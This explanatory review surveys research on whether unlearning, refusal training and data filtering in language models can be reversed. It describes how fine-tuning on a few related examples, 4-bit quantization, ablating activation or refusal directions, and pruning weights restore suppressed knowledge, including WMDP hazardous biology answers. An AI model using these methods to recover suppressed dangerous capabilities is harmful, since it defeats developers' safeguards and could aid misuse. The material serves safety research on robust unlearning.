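# Can suppressing a capability in an AI model make it easier to relearn later?

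## Suppression, relearning and what "easier" is compared with

In AI safety, suppression is any training or editing that lowers a model's performance on a skill, whether or not the underlying knowledge is gone. Developers use it on skills they don't want to offer to every user, such as designing pathogens or breaking into computer networks. Relearning is further training that brings a suppressed skill back, and often little is needed. Some results suggest that suppression itself speeds the skill's return. If that holds in general, a safeguard could help an attacker, which would weaken developers' claims that their safeguards resist tampering.

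Whether suppressing a skill makes it easier to relearn depends partly on what relearning is compared with. After suppression, a model may relearn the skill faster than a model that never had it could learn it, but still need more training than if nobody had suppressed the skill.

### How developers teach skills and suppress them

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units influence one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes development in stages, starting with collecting and cleaning the training data. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through a network that starts with random weights, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part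 of one). This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands or more specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model, for instance by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples.

Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights private and let users reach the model only through a website or a programming interface. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model however they like, including to make it relearn a skill that the developer suppressed. Fine-tuning for that purpose is called a fine-tuning attack.

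Unlearning has the most ambitious goal of the suppression methods. It aims to make a finished model behave, after further training or editing, as if it had not learned certain data or skills. The developer needs a forget set of text whose effect should disappear and a retain set of text on which performance should not change. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives the usual standard of success, which is that the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the forget set.

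The simplest way to attempt this is to run training backwards. Ordinary training lowers a quantity called the loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the token $x_t$ after the tokens before it. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, raised the loss instead, on the passages they wanted a model to forget. This is gradient ascent. A few updates were enough in models of up to 2.7 billion parameters (roughly, weights), mostly with little harm to general ability, although forgetting many passages at once damaged the models substantially. A common variant guards against such damage with a second term. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, write its objective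 as $-L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$: as training minimises the sum, the model gets worse on the forget set and holds its level on the retain set.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, targets a model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces as it processes text, rather than its output probabilities. On the forget set, RMU pushes the activations at certain layers towards a random direction, so that later layers receive little useful information. On the retain set, a second term in the training loss keeps the activations close to those of the model before unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced RMU along with a test that much of the later work uses, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 4,157 four-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of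 hazardous knowledge, so a model with a high score may still be unable to help anybody build a weapon.

Refusal training aims only to make a model decline certain requests, and the model may still be able to fulfil them. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's model o3 two versions of a question about igniting pyrotechnic material. Both asked for the same information, but one hinted more strongly at a bad purpose. The model refused that one and answered the other in full, so it clearly had the information it withheld. (For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to training based on the safety of the answer rather than the apparent purpose of the request.) An attacker who fine-tunes a refusal-trained model may therefore only need to stop it from refusing, without restoring any knowledge.

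Data filtering leaves material about a skill out of the training data, so it withholds the skill rather than removing it after the model has learned it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out medical content as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They argue that safeguards added after pre-training leave the capability in the base model, where attackers can get at it. A filtered model may still learn something about the filtered subject. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from stray French phrases in English documents.

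### Savings

If a model relearns a skill in a hundred steps, it is hard to tell whether that is fast. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists "relearn time" among the standard measures of unlearning. This is the number of passes through the forgotten data that a model needs to regain its old accuracy. A short relearn time suggests that information remains, but the survey rates the measure as weak. That seems reasonable, since some skills are quick to learn even for a model that never had them.

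Savings are an attempt to correct for this. In *Memory* (1885), the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described timing himself in 1879 and 1880 as he relearned lists of nonsense syllables he had once known by heart. After a day, he still saved about a third of the original work. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, write savings as $(L - L_t)/L$, where $L$ is the time for first learning and $L_t$ is the time for relearning after a delay $t$. If relearning takes half as long as first learning, savings are 0.5.

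Ebbinghaus could compare himself with himself. A language model usually has no separate first learning to time, because it acquired the skill somewhere in the middle of pre-training along with everything else. A second model has to stand in for it. This is the never-taught control, a model with the same general training that was never trained on the target skill. Savings are then the training that the suppressed model is spared in comparison with it:

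$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{suppressed}}}{T_{\text{control}}}.$$

Each $T$ is a recovery time, the number of training steps or tokens that a model needs to reach a stated performance. (For the control, of course, nothing is being recovered.)

In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) applied the idea to a model of 1.5 billion parameters and 576 made-up facts, such as the element belonging to an invented place. One copy of the model learned a given fact, while another saw the same name and the same answer, but never together. Both then trained on thousands of other facts until the first copy had partly forgotten the original one. The first copy still relearned it sooner than the second. Zhou reports a gain of about 18 percent of the updates needed to teach a new fact, which is less than one update because such facts take fewer than four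 to teach. The facts faded as the model learned other things, and nobody had tried to suppress them, so the result is clear evidence of savings but only indirect evidence about safeguards.

### Easier than what?

Zhou remarks that reference conditions vary across the literature on savings. For suppressed skills, four of them matter.

The least demanding comparison is with a network with random weights. Nearly any trained model will beat it at nearly any skill, because the random network must first learn everything else that the skill depends on. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) indicates how large this advantage can be. Marosi and Antal trained models on chess games but removed the training signal at every move made in reply to check. When they put the signal back, the models learned to answer check with at most 0.10 to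 0.78 percent of the tokens that a network of the same size needed from random weights. (The share is 3.1 to 7.5 percent if one counts the steps spent restarting the training algorithm, which contained no replies to check.) So if an unlearned model regains a skill with under one percent of the training needed from scratch, that does not by itself show that the skill survived unlearning, because these chess models did as well with no skill to regain.

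Part of the advantage is also specific to the skill. Marosi and Antal taught the models an arbitrary rule, with the move labels scrambled. Models with random weights needed almost the same number of tokens to learn this rule as the real one. The trained chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many for the arbitrary rule as for the real one, evidently because ordinary games had already prepared them to learn check.

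A never-taught control is a much better baseline because it accounts for this preparation. In the same chess experiments, never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times more tokens than models that had once had the skill, even when both started from equally poor play. This is also the right comparison for a developer deciding whether to filter the data or unlearn afterwards. Lee and colleagues call the never-taught control the "oracle". A model they trained to copy the oracle's outputs almost perfectly still relearned much faster than the oracle did. The two models produced nearly the same outputs from different weights, and different weights can learn at different speeds.

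The control's reliability depends on how thoroughly its training data was filtered. Chess models trained on data that kept just 3 percent of the replies to check needed a quarter as much later training as models trained on data that kept none. A leaky filter therefore makes the control learn too quickly, so the suppressed model's savings look smaller than they are.

The more serious limitation is that a suppressed model differs from a never-taught control in two ways, because it was taught the skill and then had it suppressed. If it relearns faster, the teaching alone may explain the whole difference. Even with savings of 90 percent, suppression could have made relearning much harder than it would otherwise have been.

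To isolate the effect of suppression, one has to compare the suppressed model with the original, meaning the same model just before suppression. This comparison is also relevant to the worry about attackers, because an attacker would have the original if the developer had done nothing. But the comparison is awkward to make, because the original already has the skill. Its recovery time is therefore zero, and no suppressed model can recover faster than that.

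Two designs give the original model something to learn. An experimenter can set a target above the original's own level and see which model reaches it first. Or the experimenter can let the suppressed model relearn the skill, remove the skill from both models by the same method, and time the two recoveries. Both designs change the question slightly, because the first tests improvement beyond the original level and the second tests recovery after the suppressed model has lost the skill twice. Most attackers presumably just want to regain the skill the developer suppressed.

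The remaining comparison is between two suppressed models, one of which has had more of the treatment. The main claim here is rebound, the reported tendency of more heavily aligned models to revert faster under reverse fine-tuning, which means training towards the behaviour that alignment had discouraged. Rebound is relevant to a developer deciding how much suppression to apply, but it is not direct evidence about whether some suppression is better than none.

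### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a test of some hazardous skill has four choices per question, so guessing scores about 25 percent. Five models train on the same material about the skill. All the numbers below are invented.

| Model | Score at the start | Steps to reach 65% | Steps to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 25% | 250,000 | 400,000 |
| Never-taught control | 27% | 2,000 | 3,000 |
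| Lightly suppressed | 45% | 350 | 1,000 |
| Heavily suppressed | 27% | 300 | 900 |
| Original | 70% | 0 | 600 |

To reach the 80 percent target, the heavily suppressed model needs about 0.2 percent of the steps that a random network needs. This means little, because even the never-taught control needs only 0.75 percent. Compared with the control, the suppressed model's savings are $1 - 900/3000$, or 70 percent, so a good deal remained from learning the skill. It also overtakes the lightly suppressed model despite starting 18 points lower, which would count as rebound. It would therefore be correct to say that this model relearns "more easily" on three of the four comparisons.

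The original model still reaches 80 percent in 300 fewer steps. An attacker who would settle for 65 percent could have used the original without further training, but needs 300 steps to get there with the suppressed model. The suppression is therefore a small obstacle, and nothing in the table suggests that it helped attackers.

The choice of target also affects the savings. With the same models and the same training, a target of 65 percent gives savings of 85 percent instead of 70. Murre and Chessa prove that the target makes no difference for a learner whose memory strengthens in proportion to study time, but a network may not learn this way during fine-tuning.

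Suppression would help the attacker, compared with leaving the model alone, only if the heavily suppressed model reached 80 percent in fewer than 600 steps. If it took 500, suppression would save the attacker 100 steps. But the savings relative to the never-taught control would rise only from 70 to 83 percent, and a researcher who measured only those savings could not tell that suppression had gone from hindering the attacker to helping.

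## Evidence that suppressed knowledge stays in the model

Researchers can test whether a suppressed model still has the knowledge without the second model needed to measure savings. They change the suppressed model in a way that adds no information about the missing answers, then check whether the answers return. If they do, the model must have kept them in its weights.

Such a test doesn't need a control model that was never taught the knowledge, as long as something else rules out that the change taught the answers or made them easy to guess. But even a positive result doesn't establish how much training the surviving knowledge saves, or whether suppression made the model easier or harder to retrain than the original. A negative result is less conclusive still, because some other change might have brought the answers back.

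### Training on loosely related text

The first careful tests date from 2024 and 2025 and used models of up to eight billion parameters. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) started with a small language model, Phi-1.5, that had learned all of TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. They used gradient ascent to make the model unlearn ten of these authors. Then they fine-tuned it on material that named only one book by each of the ten, and asked it for the authors' other books. In one case, the original model gave the title "Le Petit Sultan", the unlearned model gave "Tensor Law", and the fine-tuned model gave "Le Petit Sultan" again.

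Such a title is practically impossible to guess. To check this, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never been trained on the TOFU authors in the same way, and it produced none of the missing titles. The unlearned model produced the missing title in 10 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the number of steps. It did best after 30 steps of fine-tuning, and with many more it began to repeat the fine-tuning text. Longer unlearning also made recovery harder.

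They got a similar result with a passage from a Harry Potter novel. A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had memorised the passage, and its continuations scored 0.84 for overlap with the real text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlearning with gradient ascent lowered the score to 0.19, and fine-tuning on general facts about the main characters raised it back to 0.78. With four other unlearning methods, it came back to between 0.44 and 0.72. General facts about Harry Potter don't include the exact wording of a page, so the wording must have survived in the weights.

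Their result for hazardous knowledge is harder to interpret. They made Zephyr-7B, another model of that size, unlearn the WMDP material, then fine-tuned it on general public information related to 15 of the questions. GPT-4 scored its written answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The average fell from 5.92 to 1.27 after unlearning, then rose to 6.2 after fine-tuning. But the unlearned model wrote near-gibberish, so part of the gain is restored fluency. A fluent model without the hazardous details might also have scored fairly well.

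Multiple-choice questions partly avoid this problem. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP and took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal did not by itself count as wrong. They compared three treatments of Zephyr-7B: RMU, refusal training on the same hazardous topics, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model away from forget-set answers. They then fine-tuned each model on just ten examples from the retain set. In a separate test, they left the weights unchanged and removed certain directions from the activations, a method explained below.

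| Treatment | Original | After suppression | After 10 retain-set examples | After removing directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 64.4% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 64.4% | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| Refusal training | 64.4% | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% |

Training on ten passages from outside the forget set restored 92 percent of the performance lost to RMU, and 66 and 80 percent of the performance lost to the other two unlearning methods. For RMU, that meant about 400 more correct answers. The model is very unlikely to have learned that much from ten passages, especially ones from outside the forget set. With 1,000 such passages, all three models recovered fully.

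A retain set for hazardous biology can include ordinary biology, so it may not be entirely unrelated to the suppressed knowledge. The extra training could have helped the model infer some answers from what it legitimately knew. Ruling this out requires testing with facts that can't be inferred from one another.

### Facts that cannot teach each other

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after ordinary training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer only if

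$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the unlearned weights should have looked the same if the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead. A model that merely stops giving the answer doesn't meet this standard.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a test. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of different events. They made the model unlearn all of them, then fine-tuned it on 628 and tested it on the remaining 157. If the model answers the 157 correctly, it can't have learned them from the fine-tuning, so they must have come from its weights.

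In ordinary relearning, the training material contains the answers to the test, so a quick recovery could mean that the model remembered them or that the material was easy to learn. This design leaves the answers out of the training material, so the experimenters can train the model for as long as they like without revealing them.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. One set of facts consisted of twentieth-century events and their years, another of WMDP questions with overlapping items removed. A third came from MMLU, a broad exam, with some subjects for training and others for testing. Deeb and Roger compared RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. They reported

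$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after training}}{\text{accuracy of the original after the same training}},$$

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts. Giving the original the same training is a sensible precaution, since practice with the question format might improve any model.

The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method and every set of facts from pre-training, as long as unlearning reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent. This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 70 percent on four-choice questions, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 62 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent on average, so the model would have recovered 81 percent of the original's lead over guessing.

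Deeb and Roger strengthened the unlearning method RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, by which point the model had lost nearly everything it was meant to keep. Training still brought back the unlearned years of events.

The one exception was a set of made-up birthdays that the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning. Two of the three methods left recovery rates for the birthdays below 35 percent, but the third, RMU, didn't remove them. When Deeb and Roger ran the same training on a model that never knew the birthdays, its best score was about the same, at 31.2 percent. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, so that unlearning can reverse it more easily. Training on some facts restored others even for the years of events, which seem almost as isolated as the birthdays, so a lack of connection between facts probably doesn't explain the difference.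 Tests on freshly taught facts may make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pre-training.

### Why training on one fact restores another

The idea that practising one date can help a model recall another is older than language models. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut described a network that learned a set of associations and then some others, which impaired its recall of the first set. Rehearsing a few of the original associations improved its recall of all of them. The later learning had shifted weights that the whole set shared, so correcting the shift for a few items corrected much of it for the rest.

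The same reasoning applies to unlearning. Let $g_T$ be the gradient of the loss on the training facts, which is the direction in weight space that raises this loss fastest, and $g_V$ the gradient on the held-out facts. A training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_T$, and to a first approximation the loss on the held-out facts changes by

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_V \approx -\eta \, g_T \cdot g_V.$$

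Training on some facts improves the held-out facts when the gradients for the two sets point in similar directions. If the facts are independent and the model never knew them, the gradients share little beyond the effect of the question format. In a suppressed model, both gradients also point towards undoing the suppression.

Hu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to memorise lists of names that included "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. They then trained it on lists that broke off at "Anthony". Although these shortened lists never included "Mark", the model became more likely to produce "Mark" as it became more likely to produce "Anthony". When the pair had originally appeared seven times per list, it came back in every test after 17 training steps. With three appearances it came back in 23 percent of tests, and with one it didn't come back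 at all.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that whether training text revives forgotten material depends more on the form of its sentences than on its topic. Topic had been the common explanation, based on BLUR, a benchmark in which texts closer in topic to the forgotten material restored more of it. But the BLUR texts differed in length, so some models were trained for more steps than others. When all models were trained for the same number of steps and each was scored at its best point, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, placeholder text beginning "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter did.

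The 2026 study then tested the effects of topic and question form separately, again using the TOFU authors. The model had unlearned answers to questions that gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. One training set contained the same kind of question about other authors. A second set contained different questions about the forgotten authors, including their names. After 23 steps, the first set had restored 80 percent of the names and the second had restored none. A model retrained without the forgotten authors gave none of the names after either kind of training, so neither set had taught the model to answer the test questions. The forget set has only ten authors, so the 80 percent figure rests on a small sample, but the same pattern held for three unlearning methods.

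The likely reason is that unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard wording of the answers. When the experimenters supplied the answer up to the name, the unlearned model filled in the right name about 90 percent of the time. Training on other authors' names restored the standard wording, and the model then produced the forgotten names again.

If so, varying the wording before unlearning should help, and it did. With paraphrased questions in the forget set, supplying the start of the answer produced 30 percent of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none later. After 50 steps, training on questions of the same form about other authors no longer restored anything. This is a clear improvement, but the names may still be in the weights, suppressed in a way that this training doesn't undo.

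The older experiment with names is also consistent with this. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in 9 percent of tests, no more than gibberish did, while lists of English women's names restored it in 20 percent. The numbers are small, but lists of the right form restored the pair more often than the right name did in Japanese text.

However, form isn't the only factor. In a test on biochemistry, the 2026 study replaced the key terms in a forgotten passage with nonsense words and trained the model on this version. The forgotten answers returned almost completely after about 24 steps. Training on questions and answers that resembled the test restored much less, so the recovery didn't come only from practice for the test. But the test had only five questions, and the nonsense version kept many of the passage's phrases and the name of the enzyme it was about, so it didn't completely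 separate topic from form, which is hard to do in real text.

### Recovery without training

Some methods restore answers without any training examples. The simplest is quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits and is often used to save memory. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked at unlearning methods that also protect the model's other abilities. On average, the unlearned models retained 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83 percent after quantization to 4 bits.

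A four-bit weight can take only 16 values. If neighbouring values are 0.1 apart, an original weight of 0.42 and an unlearned weight of 0.44 both round to 0.4, which erases that part of the unlearning. Unlearning methods that protect the model's other abilities tend to change the weights very little, so rounding can erase many of their changes at once. Rounding adds no information about the forgotten subject, so when the knowledge returns after rounding, that is good evidence that it was still in the model.

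Rounding a model's weights doesn't always bring suppressed knowledge back. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent to Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, after which its accuracy on the forget set was zero. Accuracy stayed at zero when the weights were rounded to 4 bits, and at 0.03 percent or less with five worked examples in the prompt, paraphrased inputs or a standard jailbreak. Fine-tuning on the forget set raised it to 78.2 percent, close to the original 78.9. Presumably the 100 rounds had moved the weights too far for rounding to undo.

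Another approach is to edit the model's activations while it runs. Each layer reads a long list of numbers, or vector, and adds its own output to it. Suppose that suppression mainly shows up as movement along one direction in this vector. Ablation removes that component. If $x$ is the vector and $d$ a direction of length one, the model continues with

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d.$$

RMU should be easy to undo, because it deliberately pushes activations in a random direction. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai examined it in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024). On hazardous text, the RMU model's activations grow much larger at layer 8, the layer its training targeted, and differ sharply from the original model's from there on. On other text, RMU barely changes them. Removing the added "junk" made the model coherent again on hazardous questions and restored much, but not all, of its knowledge.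 Arditi and Chughtai therefore suspected that a second, deeper mechanism suppressed the rest.

Łucki and colleagues found that removing a single direction raised the score to 54.2 percent, which recovers about 70 percent of the loss. Removing a separate direction at each layer raised it to 64.7 percent, as high as the original model's score. So the deeper part of RMU seems to have been reversible as well, at least for multiple-choice questions. Although they found the directions by comparing the unlearned model with the original, the directions can hardly supply the answers, because the same ones apply to hundreds of different questions.

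They also deleted weights, which can't add knowledge either. Removing 0.9 percent of the weights raised the RMU model's score from 29.9 to 54.0 percent. Removing 2.0 percent raised the NPO model's score from 29.5 to 40.4 percent.

Unlearned models don't all hide knowledge in the same way. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for a direction that controls refusal in models that had unlearned the WMDP biology material by six methods. It found a clean direction in only one model, and ablating that direction lowered the model's refusal rate from 98 percent to zero. In the other five, unlearning evidently isn't just refusal.

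### Is the machinery intact?

The simplest explanation for this evidence is that suppression leaves the mechanism behind a skill intact and only disconnects it from the output. Relearning would then be quick because the model only has to restore the connection.

Deeb and Roger built a model designed to retain the knowledge it was trained to suppress. They taught Llama 3 random birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change, until it knew 98 percent of them. Then they froze those layers, so whatever they had stored stayed there, and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays while keeping the others. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the birthdays to be forgotten and to 82 percent on the rest. Training on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other forgotten birthdays to 83 percent. A model that still stores the knowledge but has been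 trained not to use it therefore behaves like the models that underwent ordinary unlearning, although this doesn't prove that ordinary unlearning works the same way.

There is some evidence on where ordinary models suppress an answer. The "logit lens" reads an answer from a middle layer as if the model stopped there. In the original Zephyr-7B, it gives correct answers from about layer 19. Łucki and colleagues found that in the refusal-trained model, the best layer still gave 48.2 percent correct answers, although accuracy fell to 27.9 percent in the final output. Much of the answer therefore forms inside that model before later layers suppress it. In the RMU model, no layer did better than 31.8 percent, which is not far above guessing.

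The idea of a cut link therefore fits refusal training better than RMU. With RMU, the layers that would produce the answer receive noise, so the answer never forms. Ablation shows that the weights in those layers can still produce it if they receive usable input.

Gradient ascent and related methods seem to work differently. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Erase or Hide?* that common methods create "spurious unlearning neurons", units that push against the right answer while the units that support it keep working. This would help explain why deleting a small share of the weights brings answers back. It explains the NPO results less well, since neither removing directions nor deleting weights restored even half of what the model had lost. NPO's changes may be spread more widely through the model, or they may have actually damaged the knowledge.

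Xu and colleagues compared activations directly and found that, after a single round of gradient ascent on Yi-6B, the main directions of activation were nearly the same as before in every layer. The similarity dipped slightly in the early and final layers, and relearning reversed those dips. They point out that a small change near the output can ruin a model's predictions while the earlier layers go on working as before. The predictions alone would therefore not show how much knowledge the model has lost.

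Similar activations are weaker evidence than recovered answers, though. When a model processes a passage, most of the processing is general to language, and a model never trained on the passage would do much of it too. The comparison shows that unlearning left this general processing in place, but it can't show that a particular fact survived.

### When the answers do not return

Unlearning can also go too far for relearning to reverse. Xu and colleagues classify the outcomes by whether relearning restores the forgotten material and whether unlearning damages everything else. After 100 rounds of gradient ascent with small updates, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 9.1 percent, and relearning brought it back to 80.0. With updates six times as large, accuracy on the forget set fell to zero, and relearning brought it back to only 2.1 percent. The skill was lost because the larger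 updates ruined the whole model, leaving accuracy on the retain set stuck at 1.8 percent.

Before relearning, both models did poorly on the forget set, but their average distance from the original model's activations was about 12 for the first and 133 for the second. This distance therefore gave some indication of which one would recover. The pattern was similar in newer models of up to 14 billion parameters.

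The ideal is a model that permanently loses the forget set and nothing else. Xu and colleagues came closest with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 37.8 percent, though accuracy on the retain set also fell by almost ten points. Relearning on retain-set data raised forget-set accuracy to just 46.9 percent. They call the loss "seemingly irreversible", and that caution is justified, because they didn't let this model relearn from the forget set itself. In the model that had fallen to zero after 100 rounds, relearning on one tenth of the forget set restored accuracy to 67.3 percent, while the same amount of retain-set data raised it to only 0.05 percent.

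These accuracies also show the limits of testing without a control model that was never taught the forget set. The set consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code, and even a model that had never seen those texts would predict much of their content. When Xu and colleagues retrained the model on unrelated data equal in size to the forget set, accuracy rose from zero to 65.7 percent. The model could have recovered the forgotten texts, or just the general ability to read abstracts and code. Tests that use made-up book titles or independent facts don't have this problem, so they give better evidence that specific knowledge survives.

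Some of the relearned models did better on the forget set than the original, with up to 83.8 percent against 78.9. The gain probably came from the extra training on the forget set, which the original never received. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that unlearning may sharpen the features connected with the forgotten material, so that brief relearning can exploit them, which would mean that suppression makes a skill easier to improve. But one of the models that reached 83.8 percent had hardly unlearned anything, and was within about half a point of the original before relearning. The model that gradient ascent had pushed down to 16.8 percent, with the same size of update, reached only 80.8.

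## Comparisons with models that never had the skill

Xu and colleagues' experiments with abstracts and code could not show how much the model had kept from before retraining and how much it had learned anew. Comparing it with a control model that was never taught the skill, but is trained on the same material, can separate the two.

The comparison is fair only if the two models are otherwise alike, which takes some work to ensure. The control, which never had the skill, may have been trained on less text, be worse at related skills, or start the relearning test with a different score. It also needs its own pre-training run, which is very expensive for a large model, so these experiments use small models, mostly with well under a billion parameters.

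### The same outputs from different weights

Lee and colleagues tested what happens when an unlearned model behaves almost exactly like its never-taught control. In the language version, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a control of the same design on the English alone. In the arithmetic version, the control learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division, and extra English text replaced the missing problems.

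They then trained the full model to copy the control, both on the material to keep and on the material to forget. The training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the control gives to $x$ as the next token and $q(x)$ is the probability that the copy gives to it. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly, and in both versions it fell almost to zero. A model that had read a billion tokens of Korean now predicted Korean about as badly as one that had read none. No practical unlearning method can aim this precisely, because a developer who already had the control would simply release it.

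Copying might itself make a model quick to learn, so Lee and colleagues made a second copy of the control, starting from random weights. They then trained the control and both copies on the forgotten material for 500 steps at several learning rates, which set the size of each update. The copy that started as the full model relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the control at every learning rate. The copy that started from random weights took about as long as the control.

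All three models had nearly the same outputs at the start of relearning, so the difference must lie in their weights. A toy network shows how this can happen. It multiplies its input by one weight, $a$, and the result by another, $b$, so an input of 1 gives the output $ab$. Suppose a never-taught version has $a = 0$ and $b = 0.1$. A suppressed version has $a = 0$ and $b = 5$, because suppression set the first weight to zero and left the second alone. Both versions output zero for every input. Now train them to output 1, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $-b$, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the output from zero to

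$$\eta b^2.$$

The first step moves the never-taught version by $0.01\eta$ and the suppressed one by $25\eta$, which is 2,500 times as far. The two versions express the same function and differ only in their weights. The gap in step size isn't this extreme in real networks, but there too, models with identical outputs can have different gradients, and the gradients determine how a model learns.

In the language version, the full model had trained on twice as much text as the control, so it might have been better prepared to learn any language. The arithmetic version largely rules this out, because its control trained on other text instead. A more serious limitation is that Korean made up half of the full model's training data in the language version. Text about a hazardous skill presumably makes up a tiny fraction of a real training set, and a model may store such a skill differently.

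Lee and colleagues also applied three ordinary unlearning methods to the same models: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training the model to give every token equal probability on the forget set. All three unlearned models also relearned quickly. A network that started from random weights and was trained to copy the unlearned model relearned more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a control model that was never taught the skill, so they propose such copying as a defence.

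### Chess models that are equally good at everything else

Nobody removes a skill in practice by copying a control. Marosi and Antal used more ordinary methods and matched their models by measurement instead. They started with 13 pairs of chess models, ranging from 9.7 to 163 million parameters. Both models in a pair began from the same random weights and had the same amount of training, but only one received a training signal for moves made in reply to check.

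They then took the skill away from the taught model in four ways. In the first two, they turned off the signal for replies to check and continued the rest of the training for either 8 million or 64 million tokens. The third combined gradient ascent on the replies with ordinary training on other moves, and the fourth was a method like RMU. Finally, they turned the signal back on and counted the tokens each model needed before it gave legal moves a total probability of 0.6 when the king was in check.

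Training on ordinary games prepares a model to learn replies to check, so Marosi and Antal compared models that were about equally good at predicting all other moves. Models that had trained for 64 million extra tokens had become slightly better at those moves, which gave them a small advantage.

The researchers also controlled for the starting score. A model that retains some of the skill may start closer to the target, in which case its quick recovery would mean little. So they first trained the never-taught model on replies to check until it matched the other model's starting score, and counted only the tokens it used after that. It still needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as the other model, depending on how the other model had lost the skill.

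This range comes from only half of the 52 models that had lost the skill. The other 26 had already reached the target when the signal came back, so their recovery could not be timed. Leaving them out probably makes the advantage look smaller than it was.

The difference was even larger with scarce data. When the signal was restored for only a tenth of the replies to check, models that had once had the skill reached the target in 51 of 52 cases, compared with 5 of 13 for models that had never been taught it. Earlier teaching may therefore determine whether a model can learn a skill from only a few examples.

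### From molecules to English grammar

Marosi and Antal repeated the comparison with two other skills. One group of models learned to write SMILES strings, which describe molecules as text. These strings mark each ring of atoms with a digit where the ring opens and the same digit where it closes, and the models lost the ability to write the closing digit. The other group trained on web text and lost subject–verb agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are".

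If the never-taught models need $r$ times as many tokens as the others, savings are $1 - 1/r$.

| Skill | Parameters | Comparisons | Tokens needed by never-taught models, relative to the others | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to check | 9.7–163 million | 26 | 5–20 times | 80–95% |
| Closing rings in molecules | 9.7–24 million | 24 | 4–11 times | 75–91% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 300 million | 7 | 0.8–2.7 times | −25–63% |

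With molecules, relearning the skill took far fewer tokens than learning it for the first time, whichever removal method was used. Never-taught models needed 5.6 to 7.9 times as many tokens as models whose training signal had been off for a while, 5.2 to 10.7 times as many as models that had undergone gradient ascent, and 3.7 to 6.5 times as many as models treated with the RMU-like method. Relearning took only one to three updates, so each ratio could be off by a factor of about 1.5, but an error that size would not eliminate the advantage.

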